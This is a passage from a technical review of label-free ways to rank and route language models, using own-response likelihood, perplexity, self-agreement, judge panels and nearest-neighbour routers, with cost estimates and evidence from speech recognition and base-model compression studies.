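The more important difference is probably that instructions have no short right answer. When a model has to reply "yes" or "no", the likelihood of its response depends mostly on how confident it is in the answer. When it writes three paragraphs, the likelihood depends mostly on wording, and a model that writes generic or repetitive text will score well. Consistent with this, another method in the same comparison, which rated responses by how well a separate model could guess each hidden word, also did worse than random on all three metrics. More predictable responses seem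 to have been worse on MixInstruct even when a separate model scored them.

One could separate the two explanations simply by averaging each model's likelihood over all 5,000 instructions and checking which model has the highest average. Shnitzer and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Tests with newer models

More recent experiments have mostly compared models one question at a time. In the largest one discussed here, Smith and Ferrie studied models that handle images and text, selecting the most confident response to each question. They tested 34 confidence scores on 24 groups of responses and 20 datasets.

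Their yardstick was the best single member of the group on each dataset, which one would need labels to identify. That makes it stricter than the fixed choice of Llama 2 70B. These are the percentage gains and losses against it when the score was average log-likelihood, for two groups of older models:

| Dataset | Group of three | Group of four |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | −1.8 | +0.9 |
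| A-OKVQA (common sense) | −0.6 | +2.6 |
| MMMU (questions from many academic fields) | +3.0 | – |
| OCRVQA (reading text in images) | −21.4 | −3.0 |

The gains are small, and one of the losses, on OCRVQA, is very large. Part of that loss may come from the grading, since the evaluation matches strings and can mark a correct answer wrong if the model puts it in a sentence. But likelihood contains no information about the format a grader requires, so someone choosing models this way would run into the same problem.

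No other confidence score was reliably better. The leading ones came within half a percent of the best result in only about 30% of experiments, and one of them ranked that high because of a formatting quirk. That score is the probability that a model, when asked whether its answer was correct, gives "True" as the first token of its reply. GLM-4.6V nearly always begins its reply with a formatting marker, so its score was close to zero however it rated its answer.

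The scoring error happened to help when GLM-4.6V was paired with a stronger model, Qwen3.5-9B. On MMMU, GLM-4.6V alone got 62.5% and Qwen alone got 72.3%. The faulty score almost always rejected GLM's answers, so the pair got 72.5%. A corrected version found the word "True" wherever it appeared in the reply, which allowed GLM's high confidence to count. Accuracy then fell to 66.7%, well below Qwen alone, because GLM was confident enough for its answers to be chosen on many questions it got wrong.

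The results reversed with a different version of Qwen. In its reasoning mode, Qwen also begins its responses with a marker, so the faulty score gave 62.4%, about the same as GLM alone. The corrected score gave 70.7%, higher than Qwen's own 67.7% in that mode. The same method went from a loss of almost 6 points to a gain of 3 with nearly the same pair of models.

Smith and Ferrie also found some evidence that confidence works better with short answers. They compared the usual prompts with prompts that told the models to give only the answer. In one group (Qwen3.5-9B, Ovis2.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B), choosing among the responses by top-k confidence scored 66.3 with short answers, against 65.7 for the best member, and 74.5 with the usual prompts, against 75.6. Short answers made confidence more useful for choosing, but they lowered accuracy by much more than choosing by confidence raised it.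 On tasks that need reasoning, it would therefore be a mistake to ask for short answers just to make likelihood comparable.

Taking several responses from one strong model was more dependable. With three responses from Qwen in reasoning mode, the corrected "True" score reached 70.0% on MMMU, while the best single run got 68.4%. Smith and Ferrie recommend trying this before mixing different models.

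### Correcting each model's scores first

Models seem to differ a lot in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares 15 models' stated confidence on 200 questions with their results. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. Token probabilities might behave differently from stated confidence. The obvious remedy for both is to correct each model's scores before comparing them.

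It's easy to correct log-likelihoods so much that they can no longer be used to rank models. For example, we could standardize each model's log-likelihoods on a task by subtracting that model's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This would make an unusually confident response from one model comparable to an unusually confident response from another, but it would also give every model an average of zero on the task. A correction for ranking has to use information beyond the model's own log-likelihoods on that task, such as labels, other tasks or other models.

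*Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* rescales perplexity to a 0-to-10 score, with endpoints based on the range of perplexities on a held-out set of summaries. A perplexity of 1.2 or less scores 10, and one of 8.5 or more scores 0. Fitting separate endpoints to each model would lower the scores of a model that was overconfident everywhere, but also those of a model that was confident because it was good. The paper gives perplexity only 20–40% of the weight in its combined score and gives the rest to agreement between models, because a model can write a fluent and confident summary that misreads the code.

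Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, use other models for the correction. Every model scores every response by average log-likelihood, and the system selects the response with the highest mean score. Suppose model i gives every text a log-likelihood that is too high by bᵢ. If each model scores only its own response, model i's response scores bᵢ too high. If all models score all responses, every response's mean is too high by the same amount, the mean of the b's, so the biases don't affect the ranking. The correction is only partial if a model is overconfident just about its own text, because its score for that text still counts toward the mean.

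Agrawal and colleagues tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Ministral and Llama families. They used the score only when no answer had a clear majority, and compared it with breaking the tie at random:

| Test | Random tie-break | Shared likelihood score | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 83.9% | 89.0% | 94.6% |
| Six MMLU subjects | 54.5% | 57.9% | 72.2% |
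| GSM8K, after the models debate | 81.0% | 84.9% | 90.0% |

The shared score clearly contains some information about which response is right. How much of that comes from the correction is unknown, because Agrawal and colleagues don't compare it with letting each model score only its own response. A random tie-break is also an easy baseline to beat. On GSM8K without debate, pooling three responses from each model and using the score gave 77.2%, while taking nine responses from Qwen alone gave 82.6%. The score couldn't make up for the weaker models' responses. (They also report a jump from 47.9% to 70.0% on GSM8K with one response per model, but this is hard to trust. Applying the score to all questions gave 71.0%, which is above the 70.0% they list as the upper bound.)

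Another possible reference is the base model that a post-trained model came from. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a way to use the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without labels. This might make assistants from different developers more comparable if their base models were all well calibrated, but the paper measures how well confidence matches accuracy within each model, so it doesn't test whether the correction helps rank models. The method also requires access to the base model, which developers don't always release.

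### Thresholds fitted on labeled data

With labels from an older task, one can fit the correction directly. Shnitzer and colleagues mention a method by Garg and colleagues (2022) that sets a threshold on a model's confidence so that the share of responses above it equals the model's accuracy on the labeled questions. On a new task without labels, the share of responses above the same threshold is the estimate of the model's accuracy.

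Here is how that would work for two invented models:

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the labeled task | 70% | 60% |
| Threshold that 70% or 60% of responses exceed | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Share of responses above it on the new task | 55% | 50% |
| Estimated accuracy on the new task | 55% | 50% |

Model H is generally more confident, so it needs a stricter threshold, and the method ranks it below G even if H's average log-likelihood on the new task is higher. Own-response likelihood lacks this correction. The correction depends on each model's overconfidence staying about the same from the old task to the new one, which can't be checked without labels from the new task.

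Shnitzer and colleagues say that most methods in this family are hard to extend to generated text, and that some need labeled data closely related to the new task. When such data exists, a likelihood threshold can at least be useful for a single model, where the score only has to separate that model's better answers from its worse ones. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) calibrates a threshold on the average negative log-likelihood of a model's own answers to trivia questions to decide which answers to accept.

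### Agreement as an alternative

Self-agreement, the share of a model's sampled answers that agree, is the basis of majority voting and can also serve as a score for comparing models. As a percentage, it seems to mean the same thing for every model. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that self-agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset. It also describes a method that gets the same information with less computation. The method records only whether two answers to each question match, pools the results over many questions, and fits a rising curve from a confidence score to the chance of a match. This would put different models' scores on one scale without labels, but the scale measures consistency, and a model can consistently give wrong answers.

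Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shows how much this matters when comparing models. Ding analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question in each run. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the two comparisons between model sizes came out like this:

| Comparison | Model | Self-agreement | Majority answer correct |
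|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium | GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 83% | 51% |
| Medium and large | GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% |

Ranking the models by self-agreement put the small and medium ones in the right order. But the large model's self-agreement was 7 points higher than the medium model's, although it was no more accurate. When Ding compared those two again under more controlled conditions on 48 questions, they had the same accuracy, and the large model's self-agreement was still 7 points higher. The result was similar for three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent but got 58% right, compared with 63% for Sonnet 4.6. That gap is only two or three questions, so it's weak evidence on its own.

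Ding also simulated a system that sends a question to a more expensive model when the cheaper one gives inconsistent answers. It reached 36% accuracy at best, compared with 40% for always using GPT-4.1 mini and 44% for a perfect choice of model on each question. Using one good model throughout was hard to beat, as it was with Llama 2 70B on HELM.

Different models may agree on wrong answers more often than Agrawal and colleagues assume. They accept any majority answer without checking likelihoods, arguing that models are very unlikely to converge on the same wrong answer. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 GPQA questions that both got wrong (67%), compared with the 31% expected by chance given how often each model picks each letter. With Sonnet it was 10 of 14. Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys, but models trained on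 similar text probably share some misconceptions too. A model could then rank lower on agreement because it answers correctly where the others share a mistake.

The best label-free rankings reported so far come from models grading each other's answers. In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a pool of models writes questions for a task, answers them, and scores the answers. The ranking gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel and to questions on which the models' scores differ most. Where correct answers were available, its Spearman correlation with the true order of 13 models was 0.95. That's far above the 0.46 for likelihood on HELM, but the models and tasks were different, and a pool with a wide range of quality is easier to rank. The method also requires judges good enough to recognize a correct answer.

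Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do something similar with judges that pick the better of two responses. They estimate each model's quality and each judge's reliability together, so that erratic judges count for less. This brought the rankings closer to human preferences. They warn that a ranking that treats all judges as equally reliable can become more confidently wrong with more data.

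Agreement among judges can't be used as a measure of quality. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.51 between the quality scores of 32 models and how closely evaluators agreed about each model's responses. The top-ranked model, a reasoning version of DeepSeek-R1, had one of the lowest levels of agreement. Perhaps it's easier to agree that a response is plainly bad than to agree on how good a sophisticated one is. This problem doesn't directly affect Apartsin and Aperstein's method, which uses agreement to weight the judges and ranks models by the judges' scores.

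## What does it cost to have every candidate model answer first?

With M candidates, own-response likelihood takes M responses to each input, and the user needs at most one of them.

Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The 18 candidates in Shnitzer and colleagues' HELM test have 347 billion parameters in total, so generating one token from each takes about 694 billion operations. One token from Llama 2 70B takes 140 billion. Asking all 18 models therefore takes about five times as much computation as always using Llama 2 70B. The ratio is well below 18 because most of the other models are much smaller.

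This assumes that all responses are equally long. The HELM answers are mostly a single word or label, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If it writes 10,000 tokens, its response takes about 100 times as much computation as a 100-token response from a model of the same size.

Keeping every model loaded also takes more memory. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 70B needs 140 GB and the 18 models together need 694 GB. With 80 GB per processor, Llama 2 70B needs two processors and the full set needs nine, before counting any working memory. One could instead load the models in turn, but at 5 GB per second, loading all of them takes a little over two minutes, which is fine once but far too slow to repeat for every question.

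If all the models run at the same time, the user still has to wait for the slowest. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated response times on a test of agents that use tools. Two models with similar accuracy and cost, GLM-4.6 and a reasoning version of Qwen3, took an estimated 32 and 262 seconds. Anyone comparing their responses would have to wait for Qwen3 every time, even if GLM-4.6's response was always better.

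### Choosing once or choosing every time

How much this matters depends on how often one has to choose a model. Suppose a company runs all 18 models on 200 sample questions, picks a 70B model, and then uses only that model. If responses are equally long, the trial takes as much compute as answering about 990 questions with the chosen model (200 × 347 ÷ 70).

| Questions the 70B model then answers | Extra cost of the trial |
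|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9.9% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Choosing anew for each question instead makes every question cost five times as much, however many there are.

A trial can save money if it identifies a smaller model that is good enough. If a 13B model replaced the 70B one, the trial would pay for itself after about 1,200 questions. This is plausible, since the most accurate model on each HELM dataset had 29 billion parameters on average.

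Using likelihood to pick one model per dataset takes less compute than using it to pick one per instruction, and it also has better evidence behind it. The per-dataset picks beat a random choice on HELM, but the per-instruction picks did not on MixInstruct.

A single choice can go out of date, though, because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly one-token requests to 189 endpoints (each endpoint is a model as offered by one provider) for more than four months and looked for shifts in the returned probabilities. At one provider, Fireworks, they detected changes at a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year. Repeating the trial a few times a year would still add very little to the cost of answering a million questions.

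### Why scoring a fixed text is faster

Scoring a text and generating one take about the same number of operations per token, but scoring is usually much faster. When scoring, the model can process all the tokens together because the text is already fixed, so the processor fetches each parameter from memory once for the whole text. When generating, the model can't start on a token until the software has picked the one before, so the processor has to fetch all the parameters again for every token and spends most of its time waiting for them.

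A machine that reads 5 TB per second needs at least 0.028 seconds to generate each token with a 70B model, because it has to read all 140 GB of parameters each time. A 500-token response therefore takes at least 14 seconds. Scoring a 500-token text takes 70 trillion operations, so a machine that performs 500 trillion per second can do it in about 0.14 seconds, which is 100 times faster. Generating many responses at once narrows the gap, because the machine can use each parameter it reads for all of them. If it generates 50 responses together in 14 seconds, each takes the equivalent of 0.28 seconds.

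Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, measured how much time this saves in practice. They took four benchmarks that normally require generation and made two faster versions of each. In one, the model scores the correct answer and some wrong ones, and the highest likelihood counts as its choice. In the other, it scores only the correct answer. These are the average times in minutes for three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on one graphics processor:

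| Benchmark | Generation | Multiple choice | Correct answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 14.8 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 30.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 71.7 | 12.9 | 4.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | 114.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Multiple choice was more than 35 times faster on average, but the code benchmark, where models could write up to 2,048 tokens per problem, raised that average a lot. On GSM8K, multiple choice was only twice as fast.

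The multiple-choice versions also ranked base models in roughly the same order as generation did, with Spearman correlations between 0.67 and 1.00. Each correlation seems, from its p-value, to be based on only about five models, so the exact figures don't mean much. Scoring only the correct answer was far less reliable.

Both shortcuts need known answers, and multiple choice needs plausible wrong answers as well.

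### What would labels cost instead?

Once every candidate has answered the 200 sample questions, the only remaining expense in measuring accuracy is grading. If the answers are short, someone has to write 200 reference answers, which work for all 18 models. At a minute each, that takes a little over three hours. If the answers are long and open-ended, someone may have to read all 3,600, which takes 60 hours at the same speed. Using likelihood instead therefore saves the most labor on open-ended tasks, where it also seems to work worst.

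The number of labels needed depends on how close the models are. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 70% and 75%, and each answers its own separate sample of n questions. The standard error of the difference between their measured accuracies is

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ n) = √(0.3975 ÷ n)

A measured gap of 5 points is significant at the 95% level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. That requires n = 1.96² × 0.3975 ÷ 0.05², or about 610 labeled questions per model. Even with that many questions, if the true gap is 5 points, the measured gap will fall short of 5 about half the time by chance. An 80% chance of a significant result requires about 1,250 questions per model.

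Giving both models the same questions usually reduces these numbers a lot. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores, so only questions that just one model gets right add noise. If these are a share s of the total, the 0.3975 in the formula becomes s − 0.05².

| Questions that only one model gets right | Labeled questions needed |
|---|---|
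| 40% (mistakes unrelated) | 611 |
| 25% | 380 |
| 15% | 227 |
| 5% (the minimum possible) | 73 |

Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so the lower rows are often more realistic. The same labels can also be used for both models, so in the 15% case the company needs 227 labels in total, compared with about 1,220 for separate samples.

Choosing a model doesn't require 95% confidence. In the 15% case, picking whichever model scores higher on 50 shared questions gives the better one about 82% of the time, and using 200 questions raises this to about 97%. Likelihood's Spearman correlation of 0.46 on HELM corresponds to ordering about two-thirds of model pairs correctly, if the scores and accuracies are roughly normally distributed, even though many of those pairs were more than 5 points apart. The comparison is rough, because noise in the measured accuracies lowered the HELM correlation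 and finding the best of 18 models is harder than finding the better of two. Still, anyone who can label 50 questions should probably do so before relying on likelihood.

### Predicting from the question alone

Another way to avoid running every model is to predict which one will do well before any of them answers. Shnitzer and colleagues' router does this using benchmark results that record which questions each model got right. A small embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. For a new question, the router finds the five most similar benchmark questions, called its nearest neighbors. If one candidate got four of them right and another got two, their predicted chances of success are 0.8 and 0.4. To choose a model for a whole task, the router averages each candidate's predicted chances over the task's questions.

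At the time of use, this takes two calls per instruction, one to the embedding model and one to the chosen model. On MixInstruct, own-response likelihood takes 11. The embedding model can be tiny. Li and colleagues tried one with 23 million parameters, about 0.03% of the size of Llama 2 70B, and found no significant loss of accuracy in three routers. Running every candidate on the benchmarks in advance takes more computation, but developers have often done this already, and the results can be reused for many new tasks.

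The predictions are weak when the new task is unlike the benchmarks. On HELM, the router's predictions of whether a model would be right were themselves right only 59% of the time. The best version of the router allows for this. It counts the share S of questions on which it expects a model to succeed, estimates the chance p that such a prediction is right, and uses

S × p + (1 − S) × (1 − p)

as the model's score. If S is 0.8 and p is 0.6, the score is 0.56, close to a coin toss. The router estimates p from how far the new task's questions are from the benchmark questions, and it uses the best general model unless it is at least 60% sure that another will do better.

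A few labels help here too. When Shnitzer and colleagues moved 5% of the new task's questions, up to 50, into the router's data, its predictions were right 65% of the time and it chose noticeably better models. The results varied a lot depending on which questions they labeled. In another test, they limited the router to models with at most 13 billion parameters and gave it between 2 and 40 labeled questions per task. It matched Llama 2 70B while using less than a fifth of the computation per token.

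On MixInstruct, the router was trained on 100,000 examples of the same kind of instruction and got an average BERTScore of 74.75. That's much better than likelihood's score, but barely above the 74.68 from always using Open-Assistant.

Nearest-neighbor routers can also be oversensitive to wording. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) altered questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos, replacing words with synonyms or rewriting them completely. Nearest-neighbor routers often sent the altered question to a different model, especially when the candidates were specialists, which was also when these routers were most accurate. Prompting a language model to choose gave much more stable decisions.

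### Calling models one at a time

A cascade calls the cheapest model first and moves on to a more expensive one only if the first response doesn't look good enough. FrugalGPT, an early system of this kind, uses a separate scoring model to decide whether to accept each response. A cascade could instead accept a response if its likelihood is above a threshold.

If a 7B model answers every question first and sends a fraction f of them to a 70B model, the average compute per question is proportional to 7 + 70f. Sending 40% of questions gives 35, half the compute of always using the 70B model. Sending 90% or more saves nothing. The questions sent to the 70B model also take longer, since the user waits for both models.

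This is a more promising use of likelihood than comparing different models, because the threshold applies only to the small model's responses. But if the small model assigns high likelihood to a wrong answer, the cascade will accept it. Setting a good threshold also requires some labeled examples. Ding's simulated cascade, which used self-agreement instead of likelihood, was less accurate than always using GPT-4.1 mini.

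### What router benchmarks have found

Li and colleagues tested ten routers on 21 datasets and 33 models. None of the routers used the likelihood a model assigns to its own response, but the results show how much can be gained without running every model.

In the first part, the routers chose among 20 models of about 7 billion parameters, ignoring cost. The four leading routers had similar accuracy, although one of them, Avengers, mostly groups similar questions and needs no neural network training. All four came close to the accuracy of using the best model for each dataset. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from recognizing broad subjects, such as mathematics or code, so a company with a single well-defined task might gain little from choosing a model separately for each question.

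The routers still did far worse than a perfect choice of model for each question would. On questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, Avengers was right only 25% of the time. But a perfect choice is an unfair standard when there are many candidates, because some will be right by luck. If 20 models guess independently on a question with four options, there's a 99.7% chance that at least one is right, and a router could pick that one only by chance.

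In the second part, the routers chose among 13 leading models of 2025 and were judged on cost as well as accuracy. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched its accuracy at up to 32% lower cost. FrugalGPT couldn't match GPT-5's accuracy, and neither could HybridLLM, which chooses between two models by predicting how difficult a question is. The commercial router OpenRouter was almost 25% less accurate than GPT-5, though it chose from a different set of models. A version of Avengers that takes cost into account offered the best trade-off between accuracy and cost at nearly every price.

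Both benchmark papers also suggest that considering fewer models is an easy way to cut the cost. Li and colleagues found that adding candidates brought diminishing gains, and that a small set of the most accurate models beat a random set of the same size. Huot and colleagues measured how differently models perform across questions and found that fewer than ten models captured most of the variety in one large pool, and four were enough in another. Trying four models instead of 18 of similar size would cut the cost of a trial by more than three-quarters.

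### Which commercial models return token probabilities?

For many commercial models, a bigger obstacle than cost is that the provider doesn't return log-probabilities. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues checked the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, which gives access to models from more than 60 providers, and found that only 23% returned token probabilities. These included all of the available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight models from families such as Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. Their examples don't include Anthropic's Claude models.

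Since then, Google and OpenAI have removed the option from newer models. Google had introduced it for Gemini on Vertex AI only in July 2025, when *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented it as a way to build more reliable applications. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why it no longer worked (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), and was told that the 3.X models were designed not to return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that they had stopped working for 2.5 as well.

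AI SDK's *OpenAI*, the documentation of a programming library for calling models, lists log-probabilities among the options that OpenAI's GPT-6 and later models don't support. The original GPT-5 didn't support them either, so Keramati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MADRAG*, had to use the model's stated confidence instead in their essay-grading system. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, did get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, though requests for several alternatives per token often failed.

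| Models | Token probabilities for the response? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 and later | No |
| GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | Yes, in users' tests |
| GPT-5 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes, as of 2025 |
| Gemini 3 series | No |
| Gemini 2.5 | Conflicting reports |
| xAI's models | Yes, as of 2025 |
| DeepSeek, through its own service | Yes, but perhaps not for reasoning models |
| Open-weight models on one's own hardware | Yes |

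The requests that users posted for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mini had reasoning switched off. If a company normally uses reasoning, sending requests like these would measure the confidence of a weaker version of its model.

Even when providers return probabilities, they often limit how many. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) gives a maximum of 20 alternatives per token for DeepSeek. This limit doesn't affect own-response likelihood, but it allows only approximations of self-certainty and negative entropy. The returned probabilities also cover only tokens that the model generates, so they can't be used to score a reference answer or a web page.

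## Do models with lower perplexity on general text score higher on tasks?

Jelinek and colleagues introduced perplexity in speech recognition in 1977. Since then, researchers in that field have been checking how well it predicts performance.

### Speech recognition

A traditional speech recognizer uses an acoustic model to score how well the words of each candidate transcript fit the sound, and a language model to compute the log-likelihood of the words. It multiplies the log-likelihood by a tuned weight, adds the acoustic score, and outputs the transcript with the highest total. The recognizer's word error rate is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Perplexity is much quicker to compute than word error rate, so developers used it to compare language models.

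Perplexity predicts task performance well when the language models are very different. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* gives results from an experiment by Lee and Chen, who changed only the language model. Perplexities of 58, 110, 742 and 4,987 went with word error rates of 5.1%, 7.4%, 32.8% and 69.2%.

Klakow and Peters (2002) found that the relation is close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales:

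log(word error rate) = α × log(perplexity) + β

If word error rate follows a power law in perplexity with exponent α, dividing the perplexity by r divides the error rate by r^α. Between Lee and Chen's best and worst models, α averages about 0.59, so halving the perplexity removes about a third of the errors.

Perplexity is less reliable for ranking similar language models. Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, compared 50 of them on broadcast news. The Pearson correlation between perplexity and word error rate was 0.955, but Kendall's tau was 0.840, so perplexity put about 98 of the 1,225 pairs of models in the wrong order. They also built two models with the same perplexity, 134.4, but word error rates of 37.9% and 39.3%. Both models gave high and low probabilities to the words of the test text about equally often, so the difference in error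 rates had to come from the probabilities of other words that the recognizer might have chosen instead.

Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999), in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation*, found a much weaker relation. Their 47 models combined a small amount of tourist-information dialogue with a larger amount of other dialogue in different proportions. Perplexity had a correlation of only −0.36 with accuracy, while a score that compared each correct word with its strongest competitor had a correlation of 0.82. The 0.82 is probably too high, because they tuned the new score on the same 47 models. The models were also very similar, with accuracies between about 80% and 85%.

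*Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006) gives the same explanation for the weak correlation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts correct text, but speech recognition depends on how well the model distinguishes correct text from the alternatives that the acoustic model produces. Multiple-choice questions are similar, since the model only has to give the right option a higher likelihood than the wrong ones.

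Modern recognizers are often end-to-end systems, in which one network learns to turn sound into text. Such a network learns which words tend to follow which from its own training transcripts, so a separate language model has less to add. Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, tested whether the straight line still holds. They needed two lines for each system, with a steeper slope at low perplexities:

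| Task | Perplexity | α | Errors removed by halving perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks | Below 50 | 0.267 | 17% |
| | Above 50 | 0.092 | 6% |
| Spanish conversation | Below 450 | 0.046 | 3% |
| | Above 450 | 0.014 | 1% |

Better language models still helped, but much less than in Lee and Chen's experiment. The amount of extra text probably explains the difference. The English language models were trained on 80 times as much text as the recognizer's transcripts contained, and the Spanish ones on only six times as much.

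In another type of end-to-end system, changes in perplexity above about 100 made almost no difference. Zeineldeen and colleagues estimated that the recognizer's internal language model had a perplexity of 110, so an external model with a higher perplexity probably added nothing. When they subtracted the internal model's score, α at lower perplexities rose from about 0.20 to 0.29.

They also changed a language model's perplexity without retraining it. Lowering its temperature to 0.5 raised the perplexity on the English task from 34 to 135. The two lines for that task predict 21% more errors, but the word error rate rose only from 3.75% to 3.81%. Temperature doesn't change how a model ranks the possible next words, and retuning the weight on the language model largely compensates for the change in confidence.

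Formatting can have a similar effect. When Zeineldeen and colleagues used a newline to mark the end of a sentence for the smaller of two Qwen2 models, the model's perplexity fell from 356 to 167, but its word error rate stayed at 4.42%. Two models can therefore differ a lot in perplexity for reasons that don't affect performance on the task.

### Thirty-one base models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested general text as a predictor for a much wider range of tasks. They took 31 public models with between 1.3 and 72 billion parameters and measured bits per character, which is nearly the same as bits per byte for English text. They then compared it with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks in three areas:

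| Area | Text to predict | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 |
| Coding | GitHub code, mostly Python | 3 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 4 |

The Pearson correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was about −0.95 in each area. It was −0.93 for the average over all three areas. That figure covers only the 19 general-purpose models because Huang and colleagues tested each specialized coding or mathematics model only in its own area.

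A straight line predicted the overall average with a typical error of 3.1 points. If these errors are independent and roughly normal, the model predicted to score higher does so about 99% of the time when the predicted gap between two models is 10 points, but only about 75% of the time when it is 3 points.

Huang and colleagues controlled for several things that could have distorted the comparison.

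They used only base models, since post-training can make general text harder to predict without making a model worse at tasks.

All the text came from June to October 2023, the newest available at the time of the experiments. Developers rarely publish their training data, so using recent text is the simplest protection against memorization.

Huang and colleagues matched the text to the skill being tested. The correlation was much weaker when they used web pages to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict knowledge scores. Smaller mismatches also weakened the correlation. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, it was −0.890 with web pages and −0.930 with textbooks. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than either one alone.

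Huang and colleagues gave every model at most 1,900 tokens at a time. A longer window would have helped a model predict long documents, but it wouldn't have improved the model's score on the benchmark questions, which were all short. They also moved the window along the text in overlapping steps, so that the model rarely had to predict a token with little text before it.

Finally, Huang and colleagues checked whether models had been trained on the benchmark questions. For each question, they took the 20% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. If even these tokens were fairly probable, the model had probably been trained on the question. The Qwen models gave these tokens unusually high probabilities on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and scored higher than their bits per character predicted. The researchers left the Qwen models out of the correlation for mathematics.

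Leaving out models that don't fit always raises a correlation, but here separate evidence supported doing so. Whether it was right depends on what one wants to predict. If Qwen had been trained on the benchmark questions, its bits per character may have been a better guide to its mathematical ability than its benchmark scores were. But someone using bits per character to predict the benchmark scores themselves would have underestimated Qwen's. The DeepSeek-Coder models also did better on two coding benchmarks than their bits per character predicted. Huang and colleagues suspected that these models had been trained on similar tasks, but could not check.

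The test doesn't need much text. Huang and colleagues tried web page samples ranging from 50,000 to 100 million characters, and the correlation stopped improving at around 3 million, about the length of five or six long novels.

### Is the relation a straight line?

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) plotted newer coding models' scores on the same three coding benchmarks against bits per character and found no clear relation. They suspected that the benchmarks were too narrow and that some models lost points for the format of their answers.

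They therefore built a broader test that covers writing, repairing and explaining code, and predicting what it does, in several programming languages. They also briefly trained each base model further on up to 4,995 examples in the benchmarks' formats. They drew these examples from public code that the models had probably already seen, so that the training would teach the format without adding much knowledge. On one benchmark, this cut StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to 1.

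After these changes, the Pearson correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score was −0.956 on code from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024. A straight line fitted to the logarithms had a typical error of 0.057, compared with 0.115 for one fitted to the scores. The smaller error may be in logarithmic units, which would make the two hard to compare, so they are only weak evidence for the curve.

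If the curve is right, equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor. A reduction that raises one model's score from 10% to 15% would raise another's from 40% to 60%. The curve must flatten eventually, because no score can exceed 100%. Xuyang and colleagues think Huang and colleagues saw a straight line because they looked at only a small part of the curve.

The shape of the relationship between bits per character and task score affects the score predicted for a model, but not how models rank. Whether the relationship is a straight line or a curve, as long as it always falls, the model with fewer bits per character has the higher predicted score.

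The relation was much looser for individual tasks, which matters more for ranking. Code repair had the most scatter, and results for the database language SQL fitted the relation less closely than those for Python. On one multilingual benchmark, OpenCoder's 1.5-billion-parameter model beat its 8-billion-parameter model because of the smaller model's scores in C and C++.

### Giving every model the same practice

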